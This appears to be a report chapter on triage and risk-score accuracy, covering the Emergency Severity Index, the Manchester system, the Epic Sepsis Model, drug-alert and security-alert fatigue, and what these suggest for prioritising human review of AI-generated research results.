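In one of the handbook's examples, a 28-year-old woman has abdominal pain and had her last period eight weeks ago. She doesn't need lifesaving treatment. If the nurse sees no special danger at the second question, she is placed at level 3 because she will probably need blood tests and an ultrasound scan. But her heart rate is 120 and she takes 22 breaths a minute, above the adult limits of 100 and 20, and her blood pressure is low. The nurse should raise her to level 2 because she may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. The fourth question still requires judgment. Another woman in the handbook has abdominal pain and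 a heart rate of 102, but she stays at level 3 because her other vital signs are normal.

The Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, starts from the patient's main complaint. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) describes how the nurse chooses one of 52 flowcharts, such as "Headache", and works down a list of signs from the most to the least urgent. The first sign that the patient has determines the level. Unlike the ESI, the Manchester system sets a maximum wait for a doctor at each level, from 0 to 240 minutes, and doesn't ask nurses to predict the resources a patient will need.

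### Five million visits

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five doctors and three nurses first agreed on a list of critical treatments and events. In the table, "immediate" care means lifesaving care within an hour of arrival, including admission to intensive care. "Urgent" care includes the same care after the first hour, and some other treatments.

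| Level assigned | Undertriage if the patient later had | Overtriage if the patient later had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two resources and no immediate or urgent care |
| 2 | immediate care | fewer than two resources |
| 3 | immediate or urgent care | fewer than two resources |
| 4 | two or more resources, any listed treatment, or admission | no resources |
| 5 | any resource, any listed treatment, or admission | (not possible) |

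Software applied these definitions to the hospitals' records. Pairs of clinicians then reviewed 200 records without seeing the software's results, and their conclusions matched 96% of those results.

By these definitions, nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. The undertriage rate looks low mainly because few patients were critically ill. The published figures imply that about 3% of all patients, and about 11% of those at levels 1 and 2, received immediate or urgent care. Only 65.9% of the patients who received such care had been assigned level 1 or 2.

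Sax and colleagues classed only about a third of the undertriage and a quarter of the overtriage as meaningful. They couldn't count simple procedures as resources because the records did not list them consistently. A patient who needed only stitches would count as overtriaged at level 4, even though the handbook recommends that level.

Accuracy differed between patient groups. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be undertriaged and 4.6% more likely to be overtriaged. Black men had a 41% higher risk of undertriage than White women. Younger patients, men and people from poorer neighbourhoods also had higher rates of both errors. Moving these groups up a triage level would reduce undertriage but increase overtriage.

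Some missed cases had a recognisable cause. Patients who took insulin or a similar diabetes drug were 30% more likely to be undertriaged. Among level 3 patients who turned out to need an urgent drug, about half needed concentrated glucose, and more than half of the patients who needed glucose were taking diabetes drugs. Sax and colleagues suggest showing triage nurses a warning based on prescription records. A research group could likewise look for features shared by the errors it missed.

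### How definitions change the results

The 2017 study by Zachariasse and colleagues covered 288,663 patients at three hospitals that used the Manchester system. It measured sensitivity, the share of highly urgent patients whom nurses placed in the top two levels, in two ways. The narrow standard counted only patients who died in the department or went to intensive care. The broad standard also used vital signs and emergency surgery, and it had a middle category for patients who needed hospital admission or certain treatments. These are the figures for adults:

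| Hospital | Sensitivity, narrow standard | Sensitivity, broad standard | Undertriage, share of all adults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Erasmus MC, Rotterdam | 80% | 47% | 11.5% |
| Maasstad, Rotterdam | 86% | 72% | 6.2% |
| Fernando Fonseca, Lisbon | 84% | 87% | 14.1% |

The hospitals look similar by the narrow standard and very different by the broad one. Part of the difference may be because the Lisbon hospital had no data on emergency surgery or admissions to high-dependency care. Lisbon had both the best sensitivity by the broad standard and the most undertriage, which is possible because the undertriage figures in the last column also count patients of medium urgency whom nurses placed too low.

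Zachariasse and colleagues (2019) reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage systems, but 25 of the systems had only one published evaluation. Sensitivity for adults who went to intensive care ranged from 58% to 88%, and no system was clearly better than the others. Performance varied so much, even for the same system, that a study from one hospital may be a poor guide to performance at another. A research group should therefore test a score on the group's own results, even if the score worked well elsewhere.

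Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, combined 27 studies and estimated a sensitivity of about 82% for both deaths and intensive care admissions. This is higher than the 65.9% found in California, perhaps because the Californian definition included many treatments that don't lead to intensive care. Wandl and colleagues say that missing a fifth of critically ill patients would be unacceptable if triage were the only check, but doctors and nurses examine patients again afterwards. A research result left unread after triage may not get a second check.

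The same triage level can also mean different risks for different patients. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 418,025 stays at one American hospital. The outcome was death in hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The ESI's AUROC was 0.818 for patients aged 18 to 64 but 0.754 for those aged 80 or over. The older group's risk was also about twice that of younger patients at the same levels. A risk score for research might similarly correspond to different error rates for proofs and data analyses, so a research group should check the score's calibration separately for each.

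### AI support for triage nurses

Several recent studies suggest that AI could assign triage levels more accurately than nurses do, but they tested the AI on past or invented cases. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) reports that an AI system identified more of the patients who turned out to need urgent care than nurses had at first, with similar specificity. Few of those patients had the most severe outcomes.

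*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared the ratings of nurses and two older language models with a physician's ratings of 1,505 children. Nurses were wrong by two or more levels for 1.8% of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 0.7% and Grok 3 for 5.0%. The physician rated none of the children level 1, the most urgent, so the study can't show how well the models recognise those cases.

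A model's triage accuracy can depend heavily on the information it receives. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (2026), a model undertriaged 274 of 400 invented critical cases when it received only structured data, such as vital signs. When it also received a written conversation with the patient, it undertriaged 22. Invented conversations may describe symptoms more clearly than real patients do, so the improvement could be smaller in a hospital. For research results, it would be worth testing whether a triage score works better with the full code and notes than with summary statistics.

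These comparisons don't show what nurses do with AI advice. They might ignore good advice or follow bad advice, as some radiologists did in the mammography experiment. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025), a systematic review, found only six studies to include. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol, *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, for a project that combines AI with real-time evaluation of triage. They note that researchers still lack standard criteria for how urgent a patient is.

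### What each mistake costs

Undertriage delays treatment. The California cases included stroke patients assigned to level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients in septic shock assigned to level 3 who needed help breathing. Overtriage mainly harms other patients, by taking up staff and beds and adding to crowding. Wandl and colleagues cite a study in which patients admitted during crowded periods had a 34% higher risk of dying within ten days. That doesn't prove crowding caused the deaths, and overtriage is only one cause of crowding.

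Too much overtriage can also delay the patients whom triage is meant to help. If nine patients are at level 2 and only one is critically ill, staff can't tell from the level which of the nine to see first.

For trauma centres, the long-standing targets associated with the American College of Surgeons are at most 5% undertriage and 25–35% overtriage. To see what such a choice implies about costs, suppose 100 of 1,000 injured patients have severe injuries, and a hospital can choose between three rules for calling a full trauma team:

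| Rule | Teams called | Severe injuries missed | Needless calls | Needless share of calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 120 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Middle | 146 | 5 | 51 | 35% |
| Loose | 194 | 3 | 97 | 50% |

Moving from the strict rule to the middle one prevents 5 misses but adds 21 needless calls, or 4.2 per miss prevented. Moving from the middle rule to the loose one prevents 2 more misses but adds 46 needless calls, or 23 per miss prevented. A hospital that chooses the middle rule is therefore acting as if a missed patient is between 4.2 and 23 times as bad as a needless call. The targets alone don't determine this ratio, since it depends on how the other rules would perform.

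A target also needs a stated denominator. Under their old rules, the Swedish hospitals in the first section would have met a 5% target by one method of counting, even though more than half of their severely injured patients didn't get a full team.

### When triage affects later care

Accuracy studies measure triage against the care patients later receive, but triage also influences that care. Suppose nurses wrongly give level 3 to 100 patients who need only one type of test. If the level leads doctors to order a second type for 40 of them, a study like the one in California would count only 60 as overtriaged. Doctors also differ in how many tests they order, so whether a triage decision counts as correct could depend on which doctor sees the patient.

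Good triage can also be counted as a mistake. If a patient at level 2 recovers because of prompt treatment, a study that looks only at intensive care admissions will count the patient as overtriaged. A patient who was stable on arrival may get worse during a long wait and then count as undertriaged.

Some undertriage is missing from the data. Sax and colleagues excluded people who left without seeing a clinician, some of whom may have been seriously ill and given up waiting because they were triaged as less urgent than they were. In the Manchester study, nurses decided which vital signs to measure, and the researchers treated missing measurements as normal. If nurses took fewer measurements from patients they considered less urgent, they would have found fewer signs that those patients had been undertriaged.

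Research groups face the same problem if they read high-scoring results more carefully and so find more errors in them. A random sample helps, as it does with selective labels, but staff need to read it as carefully as the flagged results and without seeing the scores.

### Setting a limit and rechecking the queue

A research group should decide in advance what share of serious errors it is willing to leave unread. In the first section's example, staff read 100 of 1,000 results and left 20 of the 50 wrong ones unread, an undertriage rate of 40%. To meet a limit of 10%, or 5 errors, without more reading time, they would have to improve the score, generate fewer results, or keep unread results out of use.

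They would also need to check whether they were meeting the limit. To be reasonably sure that no more than 5 errors remained among the 900 unread results, staff would have to read a random sample of about 350 and find no errors. If 6 errors remained, a sample of that size would contain none of them about one time in twenty. A group that can't read that many should choose a limit it can measure, or combine samples from many weeks.

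Priorities can change while items wait. The Emergency Nurses Association says nurses should raise a patient's priority if the patient gets worse before leaving the waiting area, and record why. It also warns that pressing nurses to lower a patient's priority because the department is crowded is both common and dangerous. Similarly, a research group that runs short of readers should keep its risk scores unchanged, raise the cut-off for reading, and acknowledge that it will miss more errors.

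A research result can become more urgent without changing. The group should rescore a result when other work starts to use it, when someone finds a bug in shared code that it uses, or before an irreversible step. If the group abandons the project, it can also lower the result's priority.

A patient who gets worse in the waiting room may collapse, complain or develop abnormal vital signs, which nurses can notice. A wrong proof shows no such signs, however long it waits to be read. A research group could set a maximum wait for results, as the Manchester system does for patients, after which someone must read the result or withdraw it from use.

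## External validation of hospital risk scores

Some hospital risk scores have done far worse in external validation than in their developers' own tests. The best-known example is a sepsis warning score.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, a severe reaction to infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use health records software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

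By 2021, 170 Epic customers representing hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model, according to the AI Incident Database. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. According to Healthcare Innovation, Karandeep Singh, who chaired a machine learning committee at the University of Michigan's health system, learned that his own hospitals had licensed the model although nobody had independently validated it.

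Singh and his colleagues then tested it themselves. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the case met federal surveillance criteria, or if the record had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, their figures imply this table:

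| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The score triggered alerts for 18% of hospitalisations, with a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The same number of alerts assigned at random would have caught about 460 sepsis cases, so the score did better than chance, but it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

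Many of the alerts were also for patients clinicians were already treating. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the score flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the score missed also received antibiotics in time. The score therefore flagged about 39% of the patients clinicians treated promptly, but only about 21% of those they treated late, who had the most to gain from a warning. The alerts can't have caused the prompt treatment, because the researchers excluded hospitalisations in which staff could have received an alert.

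Epic disputed the study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and chose a low threshold that suits only teams who want to assess many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That would have been a benefit, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of those patients.

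Epic also said that customers could see the model's full formula, and that researchers at the University of Colorado's health system had found the model more accurate than the warning score they were using (MedCity News, 2021). A hospital whose current score is less accurate than Epic's model could well gain from switching. But a hospital can't tell from the formula how well the model will work on its own patients.

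### A doubtful definition of sepsis

Epic trained the model to predict which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Clinicians miss cases, and hospitals differ in how they bill. Singh thought Epic had chosen the wrong definition of sepsis, not that it had made a mistake in its calculations.

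As in emergency triage, a score's apparent accuracy depends on how the outcome is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits using three standard definitions of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.94 with the definition used for federal quality reports, 0.89 with an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3, and 0.85 with the definition used for public health surveillance.

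Even a consensus definition may place the onset of sepsis too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues found that the model typically gave 3.4 hours' warning, so a clinician who acted like those in the survey would often have started treatment before the alert. Eight cases is a small sample, though, and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a questionnaire than on a busy ward.

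### Inputs that reflect existing suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and these orders go into the patient's record. A score that uses them as inputs can look accurate because it reflects the doctor's suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this by discarding predictions that came too late to give clinicians new information. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and used the same alert threshold of 6.

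| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess how severe sepsis is. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one such order before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions from before the first order, 5% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, which is also the base rate, so an alert was no better than picking patients at random.

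Some of this fall happened because less information is available about a patient early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The larger fall for Epic's model, from 0.62 to 0.47, suggests that it relied partly on clinicians' suspicions. The study is less useful as confirmation of the 2021 result because it used the same hospital and overlapping dates.

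Epic responded that other organisations had used the model in different ways and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The most favourable result that Dutta and colleagues cite is from Cull and colleagues (2023), who found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after one health system introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison relied on billing codes, and that staff may have started to notice milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 known sepsis patients die, finding 50 more patients with mild sepsis who all survive lowers the death rate from 20% to 13% without saving anyone.

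The same problem could arise in a research group. The score in the first section caught 30 of 50 wrong results by flagging 100 of 1,000. Suppose reviewers had already questioned 100 results, including 30 of the wrong ones, and the score used their comments as an input. Of the 100 results it flagged, 55 might be ones that reviewers had already questioned, including 29 wrong ones. Only one of the other 45 would be wrong, or 2.2%. Reviewers would do just as well by picking at random from the 900 results that nobody had questioned, since 20 of those are wrong. The score would therefore not help them find errors they had missed, even though its sensitivity would still be 60% and its predictive value 30%.

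### Differences between hospitals

A score can also fail because a hospital's patients differ from those used to build it. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals. The original model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very ill patients.

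A high overall AUROC can hide weaker performance among admitted patients. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by emergency patients who went home, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Ranking these patients below those who stayed could account for much of the model's high overall AUROC.

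A score for AI-generated research could look good for a similar reason. If proofs are wrong far more often than routine plots, a score that rates every proof as risky will have a high AUROC across all results, but it won't help readers decide which of two proofs to check.

### Change over time

A score that works at first can become less accurate. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* mentions an analysis by the news outlet STAT, which found that the predictive value of Epic's algorithm had dropped significantly over time. Dutta and colleagues found no such decline in the later version, but they followed it for less than six months.

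The definition of the outcome can also change. Epic noted in a statement in Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed its first model. The number of alerts can change even if the ranking does not. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the model ranked patients about equally well in groups with and without COVID-19, but the number of alerts differed greatly between the groups. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the difference in alerts.

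### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It uses a different statistical method and the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital system can train it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

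| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before clinicians recognised it | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

These results are much better than those of 2021 and close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The revised model also remained useful before clinicians had recognised the sepsis, whereas the original model at Michigan did not. However, thresholds differed too much between systems for one to safely copy another's. At every system, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

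Comparing 0.63 with 0.92 would exaggerate the improvement, because the hospitals and the definition of sepsis also changed. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both models on the same encounters. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the revised model did better at every site.

The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. They made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. If Michigan's excluded cases counted as misses, the model's sensitivity there would be about 42% instead of 60%.

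Selective labels are also still a problem, because Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. Live alerts could prompt those orders and make the model look more accurate, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version went live. Dutta and colleagues avoided this risk by hiding the scores from clinicians, and they found an AUROC of 0.89, which suggests that live alerts don't explain the good results.

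They also report no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only predictions from before treatment, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75 before the first order for a lactate test. A measure of precision rose, however, so the comparison may have included a larger share of very ill patients, who are harder to rank.

A model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate it per patient or per prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalisations. The revised model's AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the usual method, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. Clinicians see one prediction at a time and can't know whether a higher one will follow, so the usual method may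 overstate how informative each score is.

None of these studies tested whether the revised model saves lives. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### When cost stands in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the cost-based score mentioned earlier, which helps American health systems decide which patients get extra care. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

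The researchers compared risk scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The bias arose because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly due to Black patients' lower access to care.

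To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the score's developer to test a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

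An external validation that compared predicted with actual costs would have missed this bias. The researchers found it because they had a separate measure of illness. A research group would risk a similar bias if it trained a score to predict how many hours reviewers spent on each result, because reviewers may spend more time on prominent projects.

### Checking a score for AI-generated results

Before a research group lets a score decide which results people read, it should be able to answer these questions:

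1. Who tested the score? The testers should be independent of its developer and free to publish a poor result. If the developer tuned the score on the group's past results, the testers should use later ones.
2. Which results did they use? These should come from the group's own agents and include the types of work it produces, with separate figures for proofs, data analyses and code. The testers should count errors in results that the score couldn't process as misses.
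3. What counted as an error? Someone should write the definition before seeing the scores, and the testers should try at least one reasonable alternative. "A reviewer objected" is a poor definition because it leaves out every error that reviewers missed.
4. Did the score find errors that nobody had suspected? The testers should use only scores from before the first reviewer's comment, rerun or request for changes. They should then compare the error rate among the flagged results with the rate in a random sample of other results that nobody had questioned.
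5. Is the test still current? The group should record which versions of the agents and the score it covered, and repeat it when either changes. Each new test should check the threshold as well as the ranking.

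## Logs and surveys of alert fatigue

A risk score is useful only if people act on its warnings. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to warnings after seeing many that needed no action. Most of the evidence on it comes from logs, surveys and interviews.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

When doctors order drugs on a hospital computer, *clinical decision support* software can warn them about an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination. A doctor who goes ahead anyway *overrides* the alert.

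In a review of 17 papers, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of most kinds of drug safety alerts. The range was similar, at 46% to 96%, across the 23 studies in Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. For drug interaction warnings alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) estimated an average of 90%. A later preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimated about 80%.

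A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring important warnings. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts matter. A doctor who acts on exactly those 10 has an override rate of 90%. A doctor who acts on 10 alerts at random has the same override rate but will miss about 9 of the 10 that matter.

To tell these doctors apart, someone has to judge the overrides, and the judgments vary widely. In one study in the 2006 review, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. In another, doctors overrode 48% of the correct warnings about doses for patients with kidney problems. Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% overall, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria. If a research group asks two readers whether colleagues were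 right to dismiss a warning, the readers could likewise agree closely, mostly because the group gave them the same instructions.

Few overrides lead to recorded harm. In three studies in the 2006 review, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of these studies also judged whether the harm was preventable. One found preventable harm in 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. However, even 0.8% would be 8,000 preventable events per million overrides, and only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

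### Too much work or too many repeats?

Doctors might override alerts because they are busy, because the alerts contain nothing new, or because they stop noticing a familiar message. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate these causes. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. About a quarter were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year.

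| Clinicians compared by | Reminders accepted, above the median | Reminders accepted, below the median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patient visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

Clinicians with more visits accepted about as many reminders as those with fewer. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% lower rate. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time had an 88% chance of overriding a repeat, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it.

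Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians grew tired of a message over time. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. It was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season may already have had the vaccine. But six reminders are too few to be conclusive, and they cite a trial in which responses to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

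The study was observational, so it can't prove that repeats cause clinicians to ignore other reminders. Clinicians may have been right to dismiss the repeats, and patients with complicated illnesses generate more reminders and leave clinicians less time for each. The findings still suggest an easy precaution for a research group. If one bug in shared code affects 40 analyses, the group should send readers one warning that lists all 40, and repeat it only if something changes.

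### Removing alerts and ranking them by severity

Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. This doubled the acceptance rate, from 7% to 14%, but the pharmacists may not have become more attentive. If they had accepted 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode, they would accept 7 of the remaining 50, or 14%. The hospital would have saved them 50 interruptions without changing their response to any other alert. To find out whether attention improved, a hospital needs to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

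Deciding which alerts to remove is also hard. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked doctors and pharmacists which common alerts a hospital could safely switch off. They found that switching alerts off for the whole hospital would be problematic, because doctors differed in what they knew about drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients.

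Another approach is *tiering*, in which the software interrupts users only for severe problems or makes severe alerts harder to dismiss. Users may still override most alerts labelled severe. In one study in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 27% of high-level overdose warnings and 53% of low-level ones, but they overrode 85% of high-level drug interaction warnings and 93% of low-level ones. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a Belgian hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the override rate was 98.5% for alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for others. Many of these patients may have taken the drug safely before, which would make even a potentially severe reaction less likely.

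*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that tiering alerts, requiring a reason for overriding severe ones, and suppressing alerts with machine learning have each proved feasible at single sites. The machine learning systems are trained on prescribers' past responses, which creates a selective labels problem. If prescribers have wrongly dismissed one type of alert, the software will learn to hide it.

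### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Detectors compare activity with fixed rules or a statistical model and raise an alert when something looks suspicious. A central system collects the alerts and may merge related ones or discard those that match an exclusion rule. A junior analyst looks up the machine, the user and recent activity, and either closes the alert or passes it to a more experienced colleague. That colleague investigates and starts a response if the attack is real.

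Attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 99% and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events. If it examines a million events and 1 in 10,000 is an attack, the results are:

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

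About 1 alert in 100 is real. At five minutes per alert, analysts would spend about 840 hours reviewing alerts, or 8.5 hours for each attack found. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch only one more attack. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A higher alert threshold could lower that rate, but it would also miss attacks, the same tradeoff as with Epic's sepsis alerts.

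*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimates the number of false alerts that detection methods from the research literature would produce. Using data volumes from 2011 and false-alarm rates that may be unrealistically low, it calculates about 442,000 false alerts an hour, which would require more than 37,000 analysts on every shift. Real security centres therefore can't be running such detectors unfiltered. The paper also cites a survey by FireEye, a security vendor, in which 37% of executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour.

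This problem is smaller for a research group that checks whole results, because its errors are far more common than attacks. If 50 of 1,000 results were wrong, the same detector would flag about 59, and 84% of those would be wrong. But many automatic checkers examine single steps. If each result had 500 steps and each wrong result had one bad step, only 1 step in 10,000 would be wrong. A checker with the same false-alarm rate would raise about 5,000 false warnings, or five per result. If these were spread at random, more than 99% of the sound results would have at least one. The group should therefore combine warnings into one score per result before anyone reads them.

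### What analysts call a false positive

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic asked analysts about their experience of alarms. The study was qualitative, so the 99% is not a measured rate. Its most useful finding for triage is that analysts often use "false positive" for a *benign trigger*, where the detector correctly detects unusual activity that turns out to be legitimate. For example, an administrator's scheduled scan can look like an intruder exploring the network. A more accurate detector would still raise this alarm unless it had access to the schedule. Similarly, a checker without access to the study protocol might correctly report that an AI agent dropped 12 patients from an analysis, even though the protocol required it.

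When harmless activity triggers an alert, teams often add an exclusion to the detection rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exclusions accumulate in collections of rules and persist. An exclusion can outlast the reason for it, and an attacker whose activity matches it will then raise no alarm. A research group that silences a warning should set a date for turning it back on.

### AI triage of security alerts

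*Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (2025), a survey by Tariq and colleagues, covers the causes of alert fatigue and proposed remedies, including ways to divide the work between analysts and AI. If an AI filter received the 10,098 alerts above and passed on 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, analysts would receive about 94 real alerts and 500 false ones, and their work would fall from 840 hours to 50.

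The filter would also discard about 5 real attacks among 9,500 alerts. Checking 1,000 of the discarded alerts at random would take analysts 83 hours, longer than reading everything the filter passed on, and would give them only a 43% chance of finding any of the attacks. The real chance could be lower, because the baggage-screening experiments suggest that people easily overlook rare targets. A centre would learn more by planting simulated attacks and counting how many the filter discards, provided the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

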